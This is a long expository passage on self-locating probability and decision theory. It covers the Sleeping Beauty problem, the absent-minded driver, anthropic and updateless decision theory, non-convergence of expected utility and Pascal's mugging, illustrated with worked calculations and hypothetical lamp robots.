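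Lewis's answer has an awkward consequence at the second step. A halfer who learns that it is Monday and updates by Bayes's rule must give a probability of 2/3 to a fair coin landing heads that evening. If tails led to 1,000 wakings instead of two, the probability would be 0.999. Some philosophers, called double halfers, keep the answer at one half even after Beauty learns the day, but they must give up Bayes's rule for this kind of evidence. The halfer's answer also depends on the narrow reference class. If the class also included 100 other moments of Beauty's life, the self-sampling assumption would give heads a probability of about 0.336.

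Thirders have to accept that Beauty knows on Sunday how likely she will think heads is on Monday, but shouldn't adopt that belief yet. Elga acknowledges that this violates van Fraassen's Reflection principle, even though Beauty has received no new information and, on Monday, has forgotten nothing. He explains that the day has become relevant. On Sunday, the time had no bearing on how the coin would land, but when she wakes she thinks it might be Tuesday, and she is woken on Tuesday only if the coin lands tails.

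Suppose two theories of physics fit all the data and start out equally probable, but one implies a trillion times as many people with your evidence. The self-indication assumption then favours that theory by a trillion to one before anyone does an experiment to decide between them. Philosophers call this strange consequence the problem of the presumptuous philosopher. Elga's argument doesn't imply it by itself, because the argument's second step relies on the known chance of a coin toss, and rival theories of physics have no such chance. One can therefore accept 1/3 for Beauty and doubt the general assumption, but one then needs another account of when the number of observers counts as evidence.

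### What if Beauty dreams?

Thirders account for most of the published positions, according to Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, which offers a new argument on their side. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands. While dreaming she knows that she is dreaming, but not which day it is. Nothing in the dream bears on the coin, so by Lewis's own reasoning heads should still have a probability of one half. Some of that half belongs to "heads, Tuesday". When the researchers wake her, she can rule out that case, because on Tuesday they wake her only after tails. If $x$ is the probability she gave in the dream to "heads, Monday", Bayes's rule gives

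$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{x}{x + \frac12}$$

Since $x$ is less than one half, so is the result. If Beauty considers the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, $x$ is 1/4 and the result is 1/3.

A halfer might object that Beauty can learn that it isn't "heads, Tuesday" but can never learn that it is, because she would be asleep. This resembles the lamp robot that didn't notice when its sensor sent nothing. Ackermans replies with a case in which the objection leads to a bad answer. You don't know which day of June it is. I toss a coin, and if it lands heads, you will die within five seconds unless today is June 1. You survive. By Bayes's rule, the probability of heads falls to 1/31. If it stayed at one half, you would be 50% confident that today is June 1.

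The halfer can also say that the original Beauty doesn't dream, so the dreaming version is a different problem. Ackermans answers that Beauty has the same evidence after waking whether or not she dreamed, so treating the two cases differently means something other than evidence determines what she should believe. This is a serious difficulty for the halfer, but not a contradiction. Ackermans also discusses a recent defence of the halfer view that accepts this consequence by choosing beliefs for their average expected accuracy.

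### The absent-minded driver

In Beauty's experiment, her beliefs don't affect what happens. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a case in which an agent's beliefs could. A driver on a motorway must take the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at each one the driver can't remember whether they have already passed an exit.

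If the driver can't randomise, the best plan is to keep driving, for a payoff of 1. But at an exit, a driver who has followed this plan is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving the motorway seems to be worth $\frac12 \times 0 + \frac12 \times 4 = 2$. The driver therefore wants to abandon the plan despite having learned nothing unexpected.

Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose the driver continues with probability $p$ at each exit. Seen from the start of the trip, this is worth

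$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The best value of $p$ is 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Now the driver reaches an exit. Every trip reaches the first exit and two thirds of trips reach the second, so the probability of being at the first is $1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5$. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate the value of using a new $p$ from here on:

$$\tfrac35\left[4p(1-p) + p^2\right] + \tfrac25\left[4(1-p) + p\right]$$

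This is highest at $p = 1/3$, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at $p = 2/3$. But a driver who used $p = 1/3$ on every trip would earn an average of only 1.

They see a conflict between two principles. One is that you needn't reconsider a plan unless your information or preferences change. The other is that you should always maximise expected payoff given your present beliefs.

In reply, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no paradox. The driver at one exit controls only what happens at that exit. The formula above lets a driver at the first exit also reset the probability for the second. Instead, let $c$ be the probability of continuing at the other exit, which the driver takes as given, and let $b$ be the probability to choose here. The driver is at the first exit with probability $1/(1+c)$, so the expected payoff is

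$$\frac{b(4-3c) + c(4-3b)}{1+c} = \frac{4c + b(4-6c)}{1+c}$$

The driver should continue for certain if $c$ is below 2/3 and exit for certain if it is above 2/3. Since the driver will reason the same way at both exits, $b$ and $c$ must be equal, which is possible only at 2/3. Exiting is then worth $\frac25 \times 4 = 1.6$ and continuing is worth $\frac35 \times 2 + \frac25 \times 1 = 1.6$, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

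The agreement arises because the factor $4-6c$ is also the slope of the planning payoff $4p - 3p^2$ at $p = c$. Changing the probability slightly at each exit, and weighting each exit by how often the driver reaches it, has the same effect as changing the whole plan slightly. So if no small change improves the plan, the driver can't improve on it at an exit either.

Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, finds this calculation unsatisfying. At $c = 2/3$ every choice of $b$ is worth 1.6, so the calculation gives the driver no reason to pick 2/3, and it is unclear how the driver could be certain of having picked it at the other exit. The criticism is fair if the calculation is meant to find the plan. But to answer the charge of inconsistency, the calculation only needs to show that a driver who already has the plan would keep it.

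Schwarz prefers to treat the choice at one exit as settling the choice at both, as evidential decision theory would. If the driver gives probability $1/(1+p)$ to being at the first exit, as a thirder does, the expected value is $(8p - 6p^2)/(1+p)$, which is highest when $p$ is about 0.53. A halfer instead gives probability $p$ to being on a trip that reaches the second exit, wherever on that trip the driver is now. Such a trip is worth $4(1-p) + p$ on average, and any other trip is worth 0. The expected value is then $4p - 3p^2$, the same as at the start, so the driver again chooses $p = 2/3$.

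The driver's case therefore doesn't show that either set of probabilities is right. Thirder probabilities support the plan if the driver treats the other choice as fixed, and halfer probabilities support it if the driver treats the two choices as one.

### Do bets reveal the right probability?

A common argument for 1/3 is that Beauty will lose money if she bets as though heads had probability 1/2. Suppose at each waking she can pay $x$ dollars for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. If she always buys, she gains $1-x$ when it lands heads and loses $2x$ when it lands tails, because she buys twice after tails. She breaks even on average when $1 - x = 2x$, so a fair price is 1/3 of a dollar. But if the researchers cancel any ticket she buys on Tuesday, she loses only $x$ after tails and the fair price is 1/2.

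In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann and colleagues give an example in which the same ticket goes from bad to good. A passenger travels through one or two junctions and can't tell them apart. Half of all journeys end after the first junction, at A. The rest go on to a second junction and end at B or C with equal probability. At each junction, the passenger can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the journey ends at C. At the start, such a ticket is worth only $25. But a passenger who buys at every junction makes an average profit of

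$$\tfrac12(-30) + \tfrac14(-60) + \tfrac14(200 - 60) = 5$$

dollars. The ticket bought at the first junction is still a bad one. The ticket bought at the second is worth $50, and the gain on it outweighs the loss on the first. If the passenger could keep only one ticket per journey, and bought it at the first junction, the average result would be a loss of $5.

Even when both of Beauty's tickets count, the fair price doesn't reveal her probability for heads. The highest price she will pay also depends on whether she thinks she is choosing for one waking or for both. A halfer who treats her choice as settling both purchases expects to gain $1-x$ with probability one half and lose $2x$ with probability one half, so she will pay up to 1/3. The four combinations are:

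| Probability of heads | She chooses for this waking only | She chooses for both wakings |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Pays up to 1/2 | Pays up to 1/3 |
| 1/3 | Pays up to 1/3 | Pays up to 1/5 |

Two of these policies would pay the price at which she breaks even, and the other two would lose money to a bookmaker. A halfer who chooses for this waking only would buy tickets at 45 cents and lose an average of 17.5 cents per experiment. A thirder who chooses for both wakings would sell tickets at 25 cents and lose an average of 12.5 cents. If the researchers cancel Tuesday's tickets, the break-even price rises to 50 cents, and the two policies that matched it before still do.

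A betting argument can therefore rule out a combination of beliefs and a way of choosing, but not the beliefs alone. It also assumes that Beauty cares about her total winnings. That is natural when one person keeps all the winnings, but less so when the two wakings belong to two copies who each keep their own. Anthropic decision theory builds on this point by looking for the best policy without first assigning probabilities to locations.

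### Which quantum branch am I in?

Some physicists and philosophers think we face self-locating uncertainty all the time. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (Wallace, 2026) argues that quantum mechanics, as physicists now use it, describes a world that constantly branches into copies of itself. On this view, if you measure a particle that could be found "up" or "down", both results occur, each in its own branch. McQueen and Müller use this case to illustrate how a process can be deterministic from outside but appear random to the agent inside it.

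If both results of a measurement occur, it is unclear what a probability could be about. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, argues that it is self-locating, meaning that it concerns which branch you are in. After the measurement but before you look at the result, you can know that both results occurred and still not know which branch is yours.

Getting the right numbers is harder. Physicists calculate probabilities with the Born rule, which squares the size of the part of the quantum state that corresponds to each result. Suppose the rule gives "up" a probability of 0.9. Two observers who haven't looked yet are in the same world and can't tell their situations apart, so splitting the probability equally between them would give each branch one half. Over 100 such measurements, an observer who gave every sequence of results the same probability would expect about 50 "up" results.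 The Born rule predicts about 90, and experiments agree with it.

Many-worlds theorists therefore need a reason to weight branches unequally. Ridley describes several attempts to derive the weights from the choices a rational agent would make or from physical symmetries, but rejects them in favour of a theory that treats past and future alike.

The Born weights don't settle Beauty's problem if the researchers replace her coin with a quantum measurement. Each result has a weight of one half, and the tails branch contains two wakings. If the wakings in a branch share its weight, heads gets one half. If each waking gets the full weight of its branch, heads gets one third after rescaling the weights to sum to one. The philosopher Peter J. Lewis argued that believers in many worlds must be halfers. *Reply to Lewis* (2009) argues that they can consistently be thirders, and that Lewis underestimates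 how much the metaphysics should affect rational belief.

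## How do an agent's values change what it does when it may have copies?

When an agent compares its options, its probabilities and its utilities matter only through their product. If world $w$ has probability $P(w)$, and action $a$ would have utility $U(w,a)$ there, the agent ranks its actions by

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(w,a)$$

Doubling a world's probability and halving every utility in that world leaves this sum unchanged. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one then multiplies every sum by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Two agents with different probabilities can therefore make all the same choices if their utilities differ in a way that compensates.

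We can usually tell such agents apart by offering a prize that is worth the same in every world. This is difficult when an agent may have copies, because a prize given to each copy may be worth twice as much in a world with two of them. The same problem arises with Sleeping Beauty, who wakes twice after tails, so we can't infer her probability for heads from the price she will pay for a ticket.

Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, shows how far this goes by replacing the money with chocolate. At each waking, Beauty can choose to get a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, or to get one with probability $p$ from a random number generator. The $p$ at which she has no preference is supposed to be her probability for heads. If two forgotten pieces are twice as good as one, she has no preference when

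$$\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 \times 2p = \tfrac12, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac13$$

If eating the same chocolate again after forgetting the first piece adds nothing, what matters is the chance of getting at least one piece, and the condition becomes

$$\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12\left[1 - (1-p)^2\right] = \tfrac12, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.382$$

Matolcsi concludes that in such cases we should ask which bet is on offer instead of looking for a probability. A reader of *Probabilities are not the right concept* objects in a comment that winning hypothetical bets differs from measuring how likely something is. Another reader adds that one should have reasons for betting a certain way, and that those reasons come from what one expects to happen. Both are fair points about what "probability" means, but neither determines what probability Beauty should assign.

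### Anthropic decision theory

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) presents a method for finding the right decision without first assigning probabilities to the agent's possible locations. The method uses only the coin's ordinary probability, the agent's utility function and the fact that identical copies in identical situations make the same decision.

Suppose that at every waking Beauty can pay $x$ pounds for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she considers what she would want her later selves to do. If all the money goes to one cause, such as lighting lamps, she adds up the gains. Tails brings two purchases and heads brings one, so a policy of buying is worth

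$$\tfrac12 \times 2(1-x) + \tfrac12(-x) = 1 - \tfrac32 x$$

She should buy at any price below 2/3. The same holds if she cares about the total welfare of her wakings. If she instead cares about their average welfare, two gains of $1-x$ count as one, and buying is worth

$$\tfrac12(1-x) + \tfrac12(-x) = \tfrac12 - x$$

Her limit is then 1/2. The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, although they agree about the coin and neither has assigned a probability to today being Monday.

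The average also depends on whom she includes. If she cares about the average welfare of her wakings and $\Omega$ other people whom the bet doesn't affect, she breaks even when

$$\frac{2(1-x)}{2+\Omega} = \frac{x}{1+\Omega}, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{2(1+\Omega)}{4+3\Omega}$$

The limit is 1/2 with no other people and about 0.664 with 100 others, and it approaches 2/3 as their number grows. The self-sampling assumption gives tails exactly these probabilities when its reference class includes $\Omega$ other observers. Armstrong therefore compares the reference class problem to a familiar problem with average utilitarianism, where decisions depend on which population one averages over.

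The same approach changes the case of the presumptuous philosopher, who favours a theory of physics because it implies more observers. Suppose two theories are equally probable, but one implies a trillion copies of an agent and the other implies one. Each copy can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the larger universe is real. An agent that adds up the copies' gains will pay almost £1, and one that averages them will pay up to 50 pence. The first agent pays more because its decision buys a trillion winning coupons if the larger universe is real, so it doesn't have to consider that universe more likely.

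### What does a selfish copy count as itself?

Selfishness might seem simpler, since a selfish agent can ignore its copies. Armstrong argues that it is harder to define than altruism. Suppose that nobody exists before the experiment. Heads creates either Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability, and tails creates both. They are identical apart from their names, which they don't know, and each wants everything for herself. Here is what buying the coupon is worth to Beauty on two definitions of "herself":

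| World | Probability | Self as this body | Self as anyone with this mind, if there is only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | $-x$ | $-x$ |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | $-x$ |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | $1-x$ | $1-x$ |
| Expected value | | $\frac12 - \frac34 x$ | $\frac12 - x$ |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The definitions differ only in the second row. If Beauty is a particular body, she doesn't exist in a world containing only Snow White, so she has nothing to lose there. If she is a particular mind, she exists in that world under the name Snow White. Armstrong suggests letting what an agent cares about determine which beings count as the same agent.

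These results depend on assumptions as well as arithmetic. Beauty can commit to a plan on Sunday, but when the agents are Beauty and Snow White, neither has an earlier self who could do so. Armstrong assumes that an agent's history makes no difference if the agents, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same, so copies with a shared goal can act as though someone had planned for them. The selfish case also requires the assumption that two problems have the same answer whenever the agents' decisions are linked in the same way and lead to the same payoffs.

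A causal decision theorist can reject this last assumption, because one copy's purchase doesn't cause the other's. Armstrong replies that any agent, including a causal one, would want other agents and its own future copies to follow the principle. That is a good reason to want everyone to follow it, but it doesn't give a causal agent a reason to follow it now, when its choice won't change what the other copy does.

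For agents that aren't identical, anthropic decision theory uses what Armstrong calls self-confirming linkings. A linking restricts which combinations of decisions two agents can reach, and it is self-confirming if both agents believing it would make it true. For identical agents, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not, because they would still decide alike if they believed it. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

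Suppose each buyer has a 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5 pence more than its face value, perhaps because of its colour. At 60 pence, both types want everyone to buy, so they can rely on deciding alike. At 69 pence, an agent who relied on this would buy if it liked the colour and refuse if it didn't, so its belief that they all decide alike could be false. Armstrong finds that neither type buys between about 67 and 72 pence. When agents differ more than this, they also need an agreed way to divide the gains from cooperating, which the theory doesn't include.

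### Choosing a policy without updating

Two years earlier, Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) had proposed a more general theory, now called updateless decision theory. It treats the agent as an algorithm $S$ that receives an input $X$, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. A world is a program that may run $S$ in several places. $S$ gives the same output everywhere it receives $X$, which *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) puts as "You're all your copies at once." The agent therefore doesn't need to decide which of those places it is in.

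In a later version, the agent chooses all its outputs together. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes $f$ for a policy that assigns an output to every input, and $M(f,E)$ for the probability of a course of events $E$ if the agent follows $f$. The agent finds the policy $f^*$ that maximises

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

and, on receiving $X$, returns $f^*(X)$. It evaluates policies from its prior and never replaces the prior with updated probabilities.

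An updateless agent still responds to evidence. The lamp robot's policy for a reading of "dark" affects only the worlds where it gets that reading. In the original example with one lamp, those worlds have a weight of 0.08 with the lamp lit and 0.18 with the lamp out. The robot therefore presses the button, as it would if it updated by Bayes's rule, which rescales both weights by the same factor.

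The two methods can disagree when an action after one observation affects worlds with a different observation. In a case called counterfactual mugging, Omega, an imaginary being who predicts choices reliably, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. From the start, a policy of paying is worth

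$$\tfrac12(-100) + \tfrac12(10{,}000) = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that has seen heads and updated on it compares losing $100 with losing nothing, so it refuses. An updateless agent pays.

Choosing the whole policy also prevents an agent from failing to coordinate with itself. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong article, describes an agent that sees a coin toss and then chooses $10 or $20. It gets nothing unless a simulation of it, which sees the opposite result, makes the same choice. In Dai's first version of the theory, the agent considers each input separately. If it gives probability $q$ to the simulation choosing $10, then $10 is worth $10q$ and $20 is worth $20(1-q)$, so it takes $10 whenever $q$ is above 2/3. An agent that chooses one policy for both inputs takes $20 in either case.

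### Can probabilities measure how much an agent cares?

An agent that has seen the coin land heads may wonder why it should pay for a benefit in a world where the coin landed tails. One answer is that it cares about that world too. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (Dai, 2009) considers four interpretations of the weights we give to possible worlds. In the first, only one world is real, and the weights are our beliefs about which one it is. In the other three, all the worlds are real, and the weights are our beliefs about which one we are in, measures of how real each world is, or measures of how much we care about each.

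Dai's main objection to every interpretation is that it is arbitrary. Before an agent has observed anything, its weights should represent complete ignorance, but even the universal prior depends on which universal Turing machine is chosen. Dai leans towards the caring interpretation because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

In a comment on the essay, a reader asks why, in that case, anyone should care about simple worlds rather than worlds where every wish comes true. Dai replies that someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real still wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets, because they would already care more about simple worlds. The reader calls this a good point but still questions what "I" would experience, since the things they tried wishing for didn't happen.

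The objection is stronger when evidence can't settle the case. In the sealed-room lamp example, the robot gives twice as much weight to the left button working as to the right, whatever it observes. On the caring interpretation, worlds of both kinds exist, and the robot presses the left button because it cares twice as much about worlds where that button works. But an engineer who built the room knows which button is wired to the lamp. If the robot wants that lamp lit, it seems to be missing a fact, and interpreting its weights as caring doesn't tell it which button works.

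Quantum branching raises the same difficulty. In an earlier paper, Wallace describes, but does not endorse, a view on which an agent about to branch has several descendants and must decide how much weight to give each one's interests. If the Born rule gives "up" a probability of 0.9, the agent could care nine times as much about the descendant who sees "up" as about the one who sees "down". That would explain how the agent bets, but not why the results of repeated measurements match the rule.

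The other problem is where the weights come from. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi (2026) accepts that they are part of one's morality and that no world is objectively more real than another. Matolcsi also rejects Scott Garrabrant's idea of caring about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity, and gives distributions based on simplicity only about 0.1% of the initial weight. One could just as well rank possible worlds by how dramatic they are and give 1/2 to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next, and so on. Matolcsi argues that simplicity appeals to us because we have already seen that physics is simple.

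Someone with these odd starting weights can still behave fairly normally. The most dramatic worlds would presumably contain dragons that defy gravity, so a person who sees everything fall at the same rate probably can't do much for those worlds. After several such adjustments, Matolcsi estimates that only about 1% of a decision's importance comes from its effects on worlds valued for something other than simplicity. Matolcsi admits that the numbers are "kind of made up" but says the conclusion feels roughly right. The estimate doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt these weights.

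The updateless approach treats rival theories of self-locating probability as different preferences. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023), Dai asks whether this is right and, if so, where the preferences are supposed to come from.

### Before and after duplication

An indexical utility function refers to "me", "here" or "now", so two agents can have the same one and still want different things. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country, right or wrong" but live in different countries. A reader of *Where do selfish values come from?* (Dai, 2011) compares the word "my" to a stored memory address, which refers to different data if copied to another computer.

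Suppose engineers copy the lamp robot and put the copy in room 2. Both robots start with the same program, the same memories and the goal "keep my lamp lit". The goal's wording is unchanged, but "my lamp" now refers to a different lamp for each robot. If there is only one spare bulb, they will compete for it.

Dai describes a choice where duplication reverses an agent's preference. After someone copies you, one of the copies can either take one unit of pleasure or give the other copy two. If you care only about your own future experiences and think you are equally likely to become either copy, you will want the chooser to give, since ½ × 2 is more than ½ × 1. But once you know you are the chooser, taking is worth 1 to you and giving is worth 0. A selfish agent that foresees this would want to change its goal before being copied.

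Now let both robots choose. Each can press "keep", which gives its own lamp an hour of light, or "give", which gives the other robot's lamp two hours. The original robot can commit both of its successors to a policy before the engineers copy it, but the best policy depends on what it cares about then:

| Goal that determines the choices | Room 1 presses | Room 2 presses | Hours of light in room 1 | Hours of light in room 2 |
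|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying: both successors' lamps | Give | Give | 2 | 2 |
| Before copying: only the lamp in room 1, where its hardware will stay | Keep | Give | 3 | 0 |
| No commitment: each robot's own lamp, taking the other's choice as fixed | Keep | Keep | 1 | 1 |

A commitment can therefore prevent the conflict, but it may make one robot serve the other. The commitment must also change the robots' programs, not just record a plan. Under Armstrong's consistency principle, an agent can commit its later self only if the later self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. The robot in room 2 remembers the commitment, but its goal now refers to the lamp in room 2, so by that goal it should break the commitment.

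The timing matters too. As *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation. A causal decision theorist will agree to pay if asked before the scan, because the agreement will affect the simulation. After the scan it will refuse, even if it hasn't yet seen the coin. An evidential decision theorist will agree until it learns that the coin landed heads. (Both results assume that the agent doesn't suspect it is the simulation.)

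An updateless agent needs no separate commitment, because it always acts on the policy that was best from the start. But its utility function scores whole courses of events and doesn't change when the agent learns which room it is in. The agent can value the lamp in room 1 more than the one in room 2, but it can't value "my lamp" if which lamp that means depends on what it observes. Dai therefore says that the theory "solves" the problem of indexical values only by assuming that the agent has no such values.

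### Where do selfish values come from?

People do seem to have such values. Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

- Its utility function could score its own percepts, as AIXI's does.
- Its utility function could score the world and never change, but contain a description of the agent detailed enough to pick it out.
- Its utility function could start by valuing everyone, and after each observation stop valuing anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

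Agents of the first and third kinds refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so they would want to become a different kind of agent if they could plan ahead. The second kind is stable, but people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. Dai suggests that people may be of the first or third kind, or may once have been and since changed.

An artificial agent of the third kind would freeze its current values and so become an agent of the second kind. A person might instead decide that letting observations narrow their concern was a mistake, and rewind their values to an earlier stage. If they rewound them to before the first observation, they would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't know which is right, and also considers that we might keep an inconsistent way of deciding because we value not becoming too alien.

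Several readers think selfishness needs less explanation. One says that you care most about your own pleasures and pains because they are the only ones you feel. Another says that the brain needs only a pointer to "whoever is running this", not a full description. Both may be right about how selfishness arises, but after copying, such a pointer refers to a different robot.

In a reply to *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a reader argues that committing in advance to care about your copies is always sensible, so not doing so is irrational. The reader compares this failure to valuing the near future so heavily that your plans keep changing, which a rational agent would resolve by negotiating with its later selves. This is good advice for a robot that will be copied tomorrow, but it doesn't show that the robot in room 2, which made no such commitment and already knows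 it has the button, has any reason to press "give".

### Which processes count as the agent?

To work out what a policy leads an agent to do, we need to know where the agent is making decisions. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent searches each world program for places that run its own program, $S$, or a different program that always gives the same output. Other programs might return only the first bit of $S$'s output, or match it on only some inputs. The agent's choice still has consequences through these programs, but tracing them requires a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which Dai leaves as an open problem.

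Dai also lists the difficulty that updateless decision theory assumes an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do. Similarly, the lamp robot may not know whether the robot next door has the same program or a revised version. Armstrong does not consider links between agents that are likely but not certain.

Even if the agent can find every process that decides as it does, it may not know which of them to care about. Suppose Omega's simulation is detailed enough that an agent asked for $100 after heads can't tell whether it is real or simulated, and it gives each possibility a probability of one half. If a simulated agent cares about money that only the real one will receive, paying is worth ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950 dollars, the same as in the updateless calculation. If it doesn't, paying is worth −50 dollars and the agent should refuse.

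Counting copies is also unclear when they never differ. *The Anthropic Trilemma* asks whether someone who runs on three processors at once gets three times as much weight as someone who runs on one, and notes that we could merge identical programs as easily as we split them. Suppose a coupon costs $x$ units of pleasant experience and returns one unit on tails. A robot runs on one processor after heads and on three synchronised processors after tails. If it adds up experiences and the processors count separately, buying is worth

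$$\tfrac12 \times 3(1-x) + \tfrac12(-x)$$

and the robot pays up to 3/4. If the three processors count as one robot, it pays up to 1/2. A robot that cares only about how many lamps are lit could ignore the question, since adding processors doesn't add lamps.

The robot might give each way of counting a probability of one half and average the two values, which would make its limit 2/3. This average treats a unit of experience on one processor as equally valuable under both ways of counting. If the robot instead treats a win on tails as equally valuable under both, whether it counts that win as one experience or three, its limit is 0.6. Neither the robot's percepts nor the description of its hardware determines which scale to use.

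## Can an unlikely location dominate a decision?

An unlikely location can determine a choice if the stakes there are high enough. Suppose the lamp robot's building has a million identical rooms, and the robot knows only that it is in one of them. Its left button lights the lamp in its own room. Its right button does nothing except in one control room, where it lights ten million lamps outside. If the robot gives every room the same probability and wants as many lit lamps as possible, it expects the left button to light 1 lamp and the right button to light an average of $10^{-6} \times 10^7 = 10$. It presses the right button, although it is almost certain that nothing will happen. A robot that wants only its own lamp lit presses the left button.

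The first robot isn't making a mistake. If every room held such a robot, pressing right everywhere would light ten million lamps, compared with one million for pressing left. Hypotheses with far larger stakes cause trouble, because a short program can describe an enormous number.

### When expected utility has no value

Suppose the robot's sensor shows how many lamps are lit in the whole city, and its utility is the next number it sees. For each whole number $n$, it considers the hypothesis that this number will be $2^n$. Describing the hypothesis might take 100 bits plus about $2\log_2 n$ bits to specify $n$. For $n = 1{,}000$ that is about 120 bits, so the hypothesis adds about $2^{-120} \times 2^{1000} = 2^{880}$ to the robot's expected utility. For $n = 2{,}000$ it takes only two more bits and adds about $2^{1878}$. The terms keep growing, so the sum diverges.

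De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that this happens whenever three conditions hold:

- The utility function scores only the agent's sequence of percepts.
- Utility is "computably unbounded". However high a level we name, some finite series of percepts that continues the agent's history guarantees at least that much utility, and a program can confirm this.
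- The prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's code.

The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility is computably unbounded below as well, it is always undefined.

The proof uses a function $B(n)$, the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs outputs. No computable function stays above $B$ forever. For each program whose output exceeds all earlier ones, de Blanc constructs an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen and then gives it utility at least as large as that output. The prior probability of such an environment has a computable lower bound, so $B$ exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often. Each time, probability times utility is at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't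 be finite. A prior that shrinks faster has the same problem if it still has a computable lower bound.

The difference between two policies' expected utilities also fails to converge. These environments ignore the agent's actions, so they might cancel when we compare the policies, but we can also construct environments that give the huge utility only after a left press, and others that give it only after a right press.

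De Blanc suggests giving up one of the theorem's conditions. An agent could consider fewer environments or use an uncomputable utility function. It could also care about the world instead of its percepts. The theorem would then not apply, but whether expected utilities converge would still depend on the utility function. The simplest remedy is a bounded utility function. The earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves, in a simpler setting, that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition already makes utility bounded if there are finitely many possible actions and percepts.

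### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) turns the problem into a story. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. Suppose the number is $10^{30}$, and you give a probability of $10^{-20}$ to the claim that paying will save them. Paying then saves an expected

$$10^{-20} \times 10^{30} = 10^{10}$$

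lives, more than the population of the Earth, for five dollars.

You could reply that $10^{-20}$ is too high. A hypothesis that takes 103 bits to describe gets a probability of about $10^{-31}$, which would bring the expected number down to a tenth of a life. This reply fails for larger numbers. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses a googolplex, which is 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros. Complexity alone would make that threat negligible only if the stranger's story took more than $10^{100}$ bits to describe, and it plainly takes fewer.

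Some readers of the original essay object that the stranger might just as well kill the people because you paid. This objection works only if the two probabilities are almost exactly equal. If the probability that paying kills $10^{30}$ people is just one part in a million lower than the probability that it saves them, the difference is $10^{-26}$, and paying still saves an expected 10,000 lives. Another reader points out that paying would encourage more strangers to make threats. This is a good reason for people to refuse as a policy, but an agent that accepted the calculation would consider the cost of being cheated tiny compared with an expected $10^{10}$ lives.

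### Hanson's leverage penalty

The stranger's claim is partly about your location. It puts you in the one position from which somebody can decide the fate of $10^{30}$ others. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that hypotheses of this kind should have a lower probability, because few people can be in such a position. If one person decides for $10^{30}$, someone picked at random has only about a $10^{-30}$ chance of being that person. Multiplying by this leverage penalty gives

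$$10^{-20} \times 10^{-30} \times 10^{30} = 10^{-20}$$

expected lives, so you keep your five dollars. The number of lives cancels, and the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger one. (Yudkowsky's version allows up to ten people to share responsibility for each outcome, and up to ten such decisions to affect each life. The penalty is then 100 divided by the number of lives, and the result is $10^{-18}$.)

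The penalty alone doesn't make expected utility converge. If "I can save $N$ lives" has probability $1/N$ for every $N$, each hypothesis adds one expected life, and there are infinitely many hypotheses. *Pascal's Muggle* therefore combines the penalty with the usual one for complexity. A hypothesis of $\ell$ bits then adds about $2^{-\ell}$ lives, and these terms have a finite sum. The combination still doesn't help the robot that wants its sensor to show a large number, because nobody else's fate is at stake.

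The penalty also depends on how the agent reasons about its location. The self-sampling assumption gives such a penalty if the reference class includes the people at risk. The self-indication assumption doesn't, so the expected number of lives goes back up to $10^{10}$. The bits needed to specify the agent's location don't always produce the penalty either. Picking out an arbitrary person from $10^{30}$ takes about 100 bits, but picking out "the person who decides for everyone" may take far fewer.

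### Can evidence overcome the penalty?

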